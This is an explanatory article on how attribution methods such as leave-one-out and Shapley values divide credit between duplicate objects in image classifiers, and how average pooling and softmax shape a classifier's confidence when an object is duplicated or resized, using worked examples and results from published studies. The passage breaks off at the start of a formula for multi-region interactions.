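# Redundant features in image classifiers and how attribution methods divide credit between duplicate evidence

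## What is duplicate evidence, and why is it hard to give credit for it?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that uses a picture's pixels to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cat" or "fire engine". To find out why a classifier chose a class, researchers compute an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. Credit is hard to assign when a picture contains the same evidence twice. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be enough for the classifier to choose "dog", so it is unclear how much credit each should get. Attribution methods divide the credit differently, in large part because people mean different things by "contributed".

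### From pixels to confidence

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network's layers combine these numbers step by step until one number per class is left. That number is the *logit* of the class, a raw score that can be negative and has no fixed scale. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

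confidence in class k = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit of j) over all classes j)

Suppose the logits are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car". Raising e to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each by this total gives the *confidence*: 0.867 for "dog", 0.117 for "cat" and 0.016 for "car". If the "cat" logit rises to 4 and the others stay the same, confidence in "dog" falls to just under 0.5, although the "dog" logit has not changed. Every confidence depends on every logit, which complicates any test that hides part of a picture and measures the confidence.

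The classifier gives each class one score for the whole picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses the example of a garden spider photographed in its web, where we can't tell whether high scores for both "garden spider" and "spider web" come from two separate objects or from the surroundings. The problem is worse with two dogs, because they share a single score. A confidence of 0.95 in "dog" could come from the left dog, the right dog or both.

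### Why every attribution needs a baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of the input value xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a *baseline* input x′. It takes F to be an output between 0 and 1, such as a confidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit instead. The two choices can give different results, because hiding a region may change the logit a lot but barely change the confidence.

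Crediting a pixel, like blaming a match for a fire, means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The network accepts only complete pictures, so a pixel can't be left out, and the baseline supplies the values that stand for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, while Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, use random noise; others blur the picture. None of these is neutral. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a value that stands for "missing" can also be the value of a real pixel, as black is in a photograph of a black dog. On medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports better attributions from baselines fitted to the individual input than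 from samples of healthy cases.

Sarpong and Commey show that the choice of baseline can change how credit is divided, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Their example is a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input) and the Shapley value (discussed below) both give each number half the credit. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only the second number changes, and integrated gradients gives it all the credit.

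### Two dogs: sufficient, necessary, redundant

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define two easily confused kinds of region. Masking everything except a *sufficient region* leaves the prediction unchanged, while masking only a *necessary region* changes it. In both cases they look for a minimal region, which would no longer qualify if any part were removed.

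Suppose that either dog in the photograph of two dogs is sufficient on its own. Then neither dog is necessary, but the pair is, because covering both leaves no dog to recognise. Each dog is a *copy*, one of two or more regions that carry the same evidence. Each is also *redundant*, meaning that removing it changes the output little because the other copy supplies the same evidence. The left dog's redundancy depends on the right dog, so if the right dog is covered, the left one becomes necessary.

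Kelly and Chockler prove a general version of this for classifiers in which revealing more of the image never undoes a classification. They show that every sufficient region overlaps every necessary region, so a necessary region in the two-dog photograph must include part of each dog.

With real classifiers, uncovering more of an image can change the label. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a widely used network, to output "ladybug". Uncovering no more than 20 further pixels changed the output to "eft", a young newt, but the full photograph again produced "ladybug". A region can also keep the label with very low confidence. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence was only 0.04 for a small region that kept the label. Kelly and Chockler therefore count a region as sufficient only if it retains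 at least a stated share of the original confidence.

### What goes wrong when one region goes at a time

The natural way to measure a region's contribution is to remove it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, and trace the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. In the simplest form, *leave-one-out*, a region's credit is the full picture's score minus its score without that region.

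With two sufficient dogs, leave-one-out gives each dog zero. Yet together they carry the prediction.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the same failure with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Masking the first 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the first value seems irrelevant. The second seems irrelevant for the same reason, so neither value gets credit for the result.

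Philosophers of causation know this problem from cases of overdetermination. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest that one match would burn down. The forest would have burned without either one of them, so neither is a cause by the test "but for this act, would it have happened?" Chockler and Halpern use a definition under which the two matches are jointly the cause, because the forest would have survived only if both were removed. Each match is then part of a cause. This is a sensible result, but it only establishes whether each match is part of a cause, and an attribution has to be a number.

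The effect also appears in experiments. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with questions about long documents, where a figure in a chart often appears again in the text. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked the location that the benchmark lists as the source. When the document contained a copy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, kept 86.2% of its correct answers. It kept 31.0% when the researchers masked every location of the fact. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct under the single mask but became wrong under the complete one. The gap is wide, but the samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and answering questions about documents is not classification.

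*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) tested four removal-based methods on eight trained classifier networks. In synthetic scenes with two or four copies of the target, each method recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies.

### The three-region example

A small example makes it possible to follow the credit exactly. A picture has three regions. Regions a and b are copies, say the two dogs, and region c is a different cue, say a lead hanging on the wall. The score is 0.6 if a or b is visible, plus 0.4 if c is visible. Hidden regions take the value of the baseline, and the baseline itself scores 0. Three regions allow eight combinations:

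| Visible regions | From the copies | From the cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| a, c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| b, c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The example is idealised because a second dog adds nothing to the score, whereas a real network may respond to it at least a little.

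Leave-one-out uses only the last four rows. Removing a or b alone leaves the score at 1.0, while removing c alone lowers it to 0.6. The credits are therefore (0, 0, 0.4), which add up to 0.4 and leave 0.6 of the score unassigned. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which covers the same arithmetic in finance, describes this as under-allocation.

Leave-one-out's division of credit looks stranger when the label matters as well as the score. Suppose the classifier outputs "dog" whenever the score is above 0.5. Covering c leaves a score of 0.6, so the label stays the same. Covering both copies leaves 0.4, so the label changes. Leave-one-out still gives all the credit to c and none to the copies, even though covering both copies changes the label and covering c does not.

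### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among people who contributed unequally. Applied to a picture, it works as follows. Start from the baseline and uncover the regions one after another in some order. Credit each region with the amount by which the score rises when it appears. Do this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, with v(S) for the score when the regions in S are visible and n for the number of regions:

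Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(regions before i, together with i) − v(regions before i)]

Three regions have 3! = 6 orders.

| Order of uncovering | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
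| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.4** |

The copy that comes first gets the full 0.6, and the later one gets nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 0.3.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the total score. The dummy property means that a region that never changes the score gets no credit. Additivity means that if the score is a sum of two parts, each region's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts. *Symmetry*, which matters most for copies, means that two regions get equal credit if they raise the score equally, whatever else is visible. Regions a and b meet this condition because each adds 0.6 both to an empty picture and to a picture that shows only c.

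The same result follows from the properties alone, without the table of orders. The score is the sum of a part worth 0.6 that depends only on the copies, a and b, and a part worth 0.4 that depends only on c. By the dummy property, c gets no credit for the first part, and a and b get none for the second. Efficiency requires the credit for each part to add up to its full value, so c gets 0.4. Symmetry divides the 0.6 equally, giving a and b 0.3 each.

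Leave-one-out is part of the same average. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows that it covers only the orders in which the region comes last, which make up 1/n of the total. When one copy comes last, the other has already received the credit, so leave-one-out never counts the orders in which that copy comes before the other.

The way masked values are handled can change the size of the shares even when the split stays equal. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compute Shapley values for "1 OR 1" and get 1/8 for each input. They average over both possible values of a masked input, so the expected result is already 3/4 when both inputs are masked, and only 1/4 remains to divide. If they had set masked inputs to 0, each share would have been 1/2.

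It is also easy to misread a copy's Shapley value of 0.3 as the loss from removing it, when that loss is zero. *MinShap* (2026) notes more generally that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when it is redundant given all the others, and treats measuring a feature's contribution and determining whether it is redundant as separate problems.

### Three answers to three questions

A method can give nothing to either copy, half to each, or everything to one of them. In the three-region example:

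| Answer | a | b | c | Sum | The question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to either | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | What would the score lose if this region alone were gone? |
| Half to each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | How should the regions share out the whole score? |
| All to one | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Which small set of regions would have been enough? |

Covert and colleagues sort the 26 methods partly by how each one summarises the effect of removal, and the options include all three approaches: removing regions individually, taking the Shapley value, and selecting a high-scoring subset.

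A search for the smallest sufficient region should give all the credit to one copy, though this can look like a mistake. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes such a search on photographs with many instances of one object, such as a basket of strawberries. The result covers one strawberry or a few, which the paper defends as a direct consequence of looking for sufficiency. It adds that methods based on local sensitivity highlight all the strawberries, since each one individually influences the prediction. That can be true only where the score still responds to each strawberry. Under the strict either-or rule of the three-region example, removing one copy does not change the score.

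Khakzar and colleagues suggest that equal credit is desirable when each copy is enough on its own, and Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two inputs with exactly the same role should receive the same attribution. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one prefers. That seems right for copies, as long as the person reading the map knows which question it fits.

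None of the three answers can settle which copy the network used. Yuan and colleagues point out that when two regions carry the same information, masking one, the other or both cannot reveal which one the model used. Swapping a and b throughout the table of eight scores leaves it unchanged, so the scores favour neither copy. A method that gives all the credit to the left dog has broken a tie, perhaps through the order in which it tried the regions, and its map is not evidence that the classifier ignored the dog on the right.

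## What happens to a classifier's confidence when an object is duplicated or resized?

In the three-region example, a second dog adds nothing to the score. Whether a real classifier behaves this way depends largely on a step near the end of the network that combines evidence from across the image into a single list of numbers. Many modern classifiers do this by averaging, so a second dog raises the logit by about as much as the first did. The confidence may rise a lot or barely change, depending on how high it already was.

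### How averaging turns a grid into one logit

A convolutional network passes a picture through layers that gradually reduce its width and height while storing more numbers about each position. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* examines five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All five reduce a 224-by-224-pixel picture to a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels and holds a *feature vector*, a list of 768 to 2,048 numbers that describe what the picture shows there. Vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and pass information between them, end with a similar grid.

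*Global average pooling* averages the 49 feature vectors, number by number, into one vector for the whole picture, with no record of which cell contributed what. A *linear head* then computes the logit of each class by multiplying every number in the vector by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant.

Applying the head to each cell and then averaging would give the same result. For example, suppose a grid has only two cells, with feature vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1), and a class has weights 2 and 1 and constant −1. The average vector is (2, 1), so the logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 4. Applying the head to each cell separately gives 6 and 2, which also average to 4.

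To see that this always holds, write hᵢ for the feature vector of cell i, N for the number of cells, w for the weights of the class and b for its constant:

logit = w · [(1/N) × sum of hᵢ] + b = (1/N) × sum of (w · hᵢ + b)

The weights can move inside the sum because the head only multiplies and adds, and the constant can too because the average of N copies of b is b. We call w · hᵢ + b the *local logit* of cell i, so the logit of the whole picture is the mean of the local logits.

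The identity is exact only if the head is a single linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* compares two versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, one with a linear head and one with a three-layer nonlinear head. The nonlinear head raised accuracy on whole pictures from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells in which the right class had the highest score fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. This may be because the nonlinear head relies on combinations of features that come together only after pooling.

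The local logits are also only loosely local. Neighbouring cells of a convolutional network depend on overlapping parts of the image, and every patch in a transformer can receive information from every other patch. The arithmetic still holds, but adding an object in one corner can change the local logits in another.

### How much local evidence the average hides

Since the head works on single cells, anyone with access to the network can see which class scores highest in each cell. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* did this for the ImageNet validation photographs, using hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, Swin is a transformer, and MaxViT combines the two designs.

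| Network | Right class for the whole picture | Right class in at least one object cell | Object cells with the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 93.7% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 33.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 94.2% | 75.2% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The detection rates of about 94% are impressive but generous, because one correct cell is enough to count as a detection. In ResNet-50, only a third of the cells in the object's box favoured the right class, though some of those cells will have contained mostly background, since a rectangular box rarely fits an object closely. The test also can't show whether a network recognised every object of the labelled class when a photograph contained several, because it merged their boxes. A correct cell on one dog counted for all the dogs.

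The gap between the grid and the whole picture is much wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the top class for at least one cell was correct. For MaxViT the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. The paper concludes that many of these errors arise when the network averages the cells. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the grid yields up to 49 predictions per photograph and the whole picture yields one. The gap narrows but remains when the whole picture is scored on its top five classes, which included the right one in 24.8% of the photographs for ResNet-50 and 49.2% for MaxViT.

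A further experiment tested whether networks can learn such local evidence from incomplete labels. Each synthetic picture contained three to five geometric symbols from 20 classes, and the training label named one of them, chosen at random. A network that recognises every symbol still can't tell which one the label names, so the best accuracy it can expect is the average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or 26.1%. ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer both came close to 26%. They did much better on individual cells, with 94% of ResNet-18's object cells and 63% of the transformer's favouring a class that was really there.

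With further training, the transformer's 63% dropped to 35.5%. Its training recipe was light, and the paper warns against using the difference between the two networks to rank the architectures. The experiment shows that evidence for several classes can persist side by side on the grid. It did not test two copies of the same class, because the symbols in each picture were all different.

### Counting copies on a 7 by 7 grid

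The identity makes it possible to calculate what duplication should do. Suppose a dog occupies 8 of the 49 cells, and its cells have a local "dog" logit of 20. Background cells have a local "dog" logit of 1. The other 999 classes have a logit of 0 everywhere. With k identical dogs that do not overlap, the logit of "dog" is

[8k × 20 + (49 − 8k) × 1] / 49 = 1 + 3.10k

If the other 999 classes each have a logit of 0, each adds e⁰ = 1 to the softmax total, so the confidence in "dog" is e^logit / (e^logit + 999), where "logit" is the logit for "dog".

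| Dogs | Cells with a dog | Logit | Confidence | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.003 | |
| 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.2 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 24 | 10.3 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 32 | 13.4 | 0.998 | 0.03 |

The logit rises by 3.1 for every dog. The confidence barely changes with the first dog, rises sharply with the second and is close to its maximum after the third. This saturation comes entirely from the softmax.

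The pattern is easier to follow in the odds of "dog" against all other classes together. Adding 3.1 to the "dog" logit multiplies these odds by e^3.1, or about 22. The odds are 0.06 to 1 with one dog, 1.3 to 1 with two, 30 to 1 with three and 666 to 1 with four. The second dog therefore raises the confidence from about 6% to over 50%, while the fourth raises it only from about 97% to just under 100%.

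Whether a dog is redundant therefore depends on how many others there are. With two dogs, removing one lowers the confidence from 0.57 to 0.06, so neither is redundant. With four dogs, removing one lowers it by only 0.03. The label stays "dog" in every row of the table because the "dog" logit is always the highest, so all the dogs would seem redundant if we checked only the label.

The credit each duplicate receives also depends on whether one measures the logit or the confidence. In the picture with four dogs, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give each dog 3.1 for the logit, because each dog adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the dogs are added. For the confidence, leave-one-out gives each dog 0.03, while the Shapley value divides the whole rise from 0.003 to 0.998 equally and gives each dog 0.25. If a classifier averages and the copies do not affect each other's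 local logits, the disagreement seen in the three-region example therefore occurs when the methods explain the confidence but not when they explain the logit.

With stronger evidence, the confidence follows the either-or rule more closely. If the dog's cells had a local logit of 60 instead of 20, one dog would already give a confidence of 0.98, and a second could add at most 0.02, even though each dog would raise the logit by 9.6.

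### When the new copy covers something

A copy covers part of the picture, and the covered part no longer contributes to the logit. Suppose the picture with one dog also shows a lead, which occupies 8 cells with a local "dog" logit of 12. The picture's "dog" logit is then 5.9 and the confidence is 0.27. A second dog on plain background raises them to 9.0 and 0.89. Placing the second dog over the lead raises them only to 7.2 and 0.57, because it replaces local logits of 12 rather than 1. A copy that covered stronger evidence than its own would lower the logit. A copy that overlapped half of the first dog would add only four new dog cells, so the logit would rise half as much as it does with a copy on plain background.

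Covering a competing object has the opposite effect. Suppose a picture contains three dogs and three cats of the same size, and the local "cat" logit is 20 in the cats' cells and 0 elsewhere. The logits are 10.3 for "dog" and 9.8 for "cat", so the confidence in "dog" is 0.61, down from 0.97 without the cats. Placing a fourth dog over one of the cats raises the "dog" logit to 13.4 and lowers the "cat" logit to 6.5, so the confidence rises to 0.997. The fourth dog adds 0.39, compared with 0.03 when there were no cats. An experiment that pastes in a copy and records only the confidence can't show how much of the change comes from covering the other object.

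### What other pooling rules would do

Averaging local evidence is an odd way to decide whether a picture contains a dog, because a small dog in a large field has the same local evidence as it would in a close-up, but the field dilutes it. In *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021) start from the observation that a picture is of a cat if there is a cat at the top left, or at the top right, or anywhere else, so pooling should work like a logical "or".

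The simplest such rule takes the maximum of the local logits. Once one dog is present, further identical dogs change nothing, as in the three-region example. Lowe and colleagues derive a softer version from the softmax. If a classifier has separate logits for "cat" and "dog", the probability of "animal" is the sum of the two probabilities, and the corresponding logit is log(e^cat + e^dog). The same formula, applied to cells instead of classes, combines the logits for "dog here" into one logit for "dog somewhere".

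This sum grows with the number of cells even when they are all alike, so the researchers divide by that number. The result is the logarithm of the average of the exponentials, or *LogAvgExp*:

LogAvgExp = t × log[(1/N) × sum of e^(zᵢ/t)]

Here zᵢ is the local logit of cell i, and t is a temperature. As t approaches zero, the formula approaches the maximum. As t grows without limit, it approaches the mean. With the local logits of the dog example, the logits come out as follows:

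| Pooling rule | 1 dog | 2 dogs | 3 dogs | 4 dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| LogAvgExp, t = 10 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| LogAvgExp, t = 1 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At t = 1, the second dog adds about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the logit, because it doubles the number of cells that dominate the sum. The third adds 0.4 and the fourth 0.3. Since each copy adds less to the logit than the one before, switching from confidence to logit would no longer make the copies' contributions additive under this rule.

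The table applies four pooling rules to the same grid, but a network trained with a different rule would learn different local logits. For this reason, *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* advises against treating pooling rules as drop-in replacements. Applying the head before or after pooling gives the same logit with a mean, but generally not with a maximum, because different features can reach their maximum in different cells.

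The choice of rule has little effect on accuracy. Lowe and colleagues trained a medium-sized network 30 times with each rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. LogAvgExp with one learned temperature lowered the error from 5.26% to 4.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.16% to 21.55% on CIFAR-100. A version with a separate temperature for each feature did slightly worse than the mean on CIFAR-100. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore respond very differently to a second dog.

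### What experiments with repeated objects found

One could test this directly by pasting a second dog into a photograph of one dog and comparing the classifier's confidence before and after. Published results for this test are hard to find, and the closest evidence is indirect. The confidences in the copy-counting table are therefore predicted from the architecture, not measured, and the local logits of 20 and 1 are invented.

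In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred artificial images by making random changes and keeping the versions that received the highest confidence from AlexNet, an early and influential convolutional network. Many of the images repeated one pattern. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements by hand, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly for many images.

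The direction of the drop fits the averaging account. Its small size fits too, because the median confidence was already 88%, which left little for the extra copies to add. But the identity doesn't apply to AlexNet, which passes its grid through further layers with weights for each position instead of averaging it. The repeated elements were also patterns and parts of objects, such as the buttons of a remote control, rather than whole objects. And since the breeding process kept whatever raised the confidence, it may have selected images in which repetition happened to help.

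An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and scores each box separately, so a second dog gets its own box instead of adding to a shared logit. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) copied an object to another place within each of four randomly chosen photographs. The strongest detector they used then found things that weren't there. In one case it labelled the foot of a copied cow near a television as a "remote".

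Four examples can't establish a rate, but a larger test in the same paper measured how often a pasted object affects the detection of others. The researchers moved an object from another photograph across 29 pictures in small steps and checked whether the detector still found each original object, with the same class and a box that overlapped the old one by at least half. An original detection changed at 20.6% of the positions. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the originals, the figure was 4.5%, rising to 22.4% when the boxes had to overlap almost perfectly. Some of this may come from a step in which detectors discard overlapping boxes, which classifiers don't have. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that the features of a box draw on pixels outside it. The same is true of a classifier's cells, which is a reason to doubt that a second dog would leave the first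 dog's local logits unchanged.

A copy's position can matter as well. The copy-counting example weights every cell equally, so it assumes that a dog in the corner counts as much as one in the middle. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) placed a reduced object in each of nine positions on a three-by-three grid and measured the accuracy of ten networks. On average, accuracy in the eight outer positions was 17.7% to 24.0% lower than in the centre, in relative terms. ResNet-50, which ends in average pooling, lost the most. Since this pooling weights all positions equally, the loss must arise earlier, in the local features. A copy pasted near the edge would then probably add less than the formula predicts.

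### Making the object larger

Doubling a dog's width and height quadruples its area. In the example, the dog would cover 32 cells instead of 8, as many as four dogs of the original size. If its local logits stayed at 20, the confidence would rise from 0.06 to 0.998.

But the local logits are unlikely to stay the same, because each cell now covers a smaller part of the dog, such as an ear or a patch of fur instead of half a head. If the local logits fell from 20 to 10, the logit would be 6.9 and the confidence 0.49. Enlarging the dog would reduce the confidence only if the local logits fell below 5.75.

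*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) explains why size matters to the local features. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which makes its response to a moved object fairly predictable. It has no comparable mechanism for size, so it has to learn from its training pictures what an object looks like at each scale. The usual training procedure distorts those sizes by cutting a random part out of each photograph and enlarging it to a fixed format, while testing uses a large central part. As a result, an object appears on average about 0.80 times as large in testing as in training.

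Two experiments from 2025 changed the size of the object and left the picture's format alone. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut the labelled objects out of ImageNet photographs along their boxes and filled the holes with generated background. They then pasted each object back at three sizes, either onto its own background or onto one from a random photograph. These are the accuracies for objects in the centre:

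| Object size (pixels) | Share of the picture | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | Vision transformer, own background | Vision transformer, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |
| 84 × 84 | 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 112 × 112 | 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |

Enlarging the object from 56 to 112 pixels, the same doubling as in the dog example, raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 percentage points on the object's own background and by 38 on a random one. The gain was probably larger on random backgrounds because they contain cues for other classes, and a larger object covers more of them. In one picture from Fatima and colleagues, a ConvNeXt network labeled a goldfish "goldfish" when it was 112 pixels wide but "sea lion" when it was 84 pixels wide.

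The results are consistent with the averaging account but don't prove it. Shrinking an object reduces the number of cells it covers but also destroys detail, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment also measured accuracy, not confidence. All three sizes were small for ImageNet, where objects fill about half the picture on average, so the results don't show what happens when an object becomes unusually large.

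Nauen and colleagues ran a similar test in which they cut objects out along their outlines and rescaled each one relative to its usual size before pasting it. Networks trained on recombined pictures, in which objects varied in size, position and background, kept more of their accuracy when the size changed, especially when the object was small. The response to size therefore depends partly on training, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the varied sizes, since the training pictures differed in other ways too. In a separate comparison of training methods, however, allowing a wider range of object sizes raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 31.6% to 43.0%.

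The available confidence figures again come from a detector. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a text describes, had an average confidence of 0.180 for small objects, 0.317 for medium-sized ones and 0.520 for large ones. These were different objects, not the same objects resized. Small objects in photographs are often far away, partly hidden or blurred, which could lower the confidence regardless of size.

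### Enlarging or zooming the whole picture

Other studies of size enlarge the entire picture, which affects the grid differently from enlarging the object alone. The two kinds of results are easy to confuse.

| Change | Object's share of the grid | Object's size in pixels | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the object alone | rises | rises | partly covered |
| Enlarge the whole picture, no cropping | stays the same | rises | all there, also larger |
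| Crop the picture and enlarge the rest | usually rises | rises | margins lost |

Enlarging without cropping is useful because the object's share stays constant. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures 224 pixels wide and tested it at other sizes. A picture of 448 pixels produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, so a dog covers four times as many cells, but the average also runs over four times as many. If the local logits stayed the same, so would the logit of the whole picture. In fact the accuracy changed considerably:

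| Picture width in testing (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, about 1.29 times the training width, which roughly cancels the factor of 0.80 by which objects look smaller in testing. Accuracy declined above 288 pixels, so larger is not always better for the local features.

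Shrinking the image changes more than the object's apparent size. At 64 pixels the grid has only four cells, and an average over four cells varies more than one over 49. The share of pooled features equal to exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the head received values unlike those it was trained on. These changes must account for some of the loss at small sizes.

Classifiers can become less accurate when photographs are cropped and then enlarged. In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) removed between 6 and 60 pixels from the width and height of ImageNet photographs and stretched what was left back to the original size. This made the objects larger, but accuracy fell in all six networks, from 85.8% to 75.0% for a ResNet and from 71.6% to 58.6% for AlexNet. Hu and Shi attribute the errors to scaling, but cropping can also cut off part of the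 object, a second copy near the edge or helpful background, and stretching blurs the picture. A fall in accuracy after zooming is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier would respond if only the object became larger.

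## How can removal tests show which copy drives the prediction?

Leave-one-out gives no credit to two copies that are each sufficient for the prediction, because it never hides both at once. The four-way test also hides both. It compares the model's output with both copies visible, only copy A, only copy B, and neither, while the rest of the image stays the same.

### Four measurements instead of two

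Two sets of invented confidences show what the test can distinguish:

| Visible copies | A drives the prediction | The copies are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| only A | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| only B | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When A drives the prediction, hiding B lowers the confidence by 0.02 and hiding A lowers it by 0.55. B still carries some evidence, because it raises the confidence from 0.05 to 0.40 when A is hidden. When the copies are interchangeable, hiding either one alone lowers the confidence by 0.02, but hiding both lowers it by 0.90.

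The *interaction term* puts a number on the overlap:

interaction = f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction between A and B is the effect of A when B is visible minus the effect of A when B is hidden. When A drives the prediction, these effects are 0.55 and 0.88, so the interaction is −0.33. When the copies are interchangeable, the effects are 0.02 and 0.88, so the interaction is −0.86. Zero would mean that each copy adds the same amount whether or not the other is visible, and a positive value would mean that the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. If uncovering a copy never lowers the confidence, the interaction here can't fall below −0.90, because the confidence rises by only 0.90 in total, from 0.05 to 0.95.

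The interaction stays the same when we swap A and B, so it can't show which copy drives the prediction. To find out, we have to compare "only A" with "only B". The Shapley value combines both kinds of information by averaging each copy's effect with and without the other. It gives A 0.715 and B 0.185 when A drives the prediction, and 0.45 each when the copies are interchangeable.

The measurement with neither copy visible is essential because if the confidence stays high, the evidence lies somewhere else. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* found ImageNet classes for which this seems to happen. With the basketball hidden, "basketball" was still the top class in at least one background cell in 98% of the basketball photographs for MaxViT and 96% for Swin. The players and the court apparently supply the same evidence as the ball. These are predictions for single cells, so the confidence for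 the whole picture may still have fallen.

### More than two copies

The interaction term is a special case of a formula for any set of regions. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from scans, uses it in this form, where S is the set of regions under test and T is the set of other regions that stay visible:

interaction of S given T = sum over all subsets L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T and L visible)

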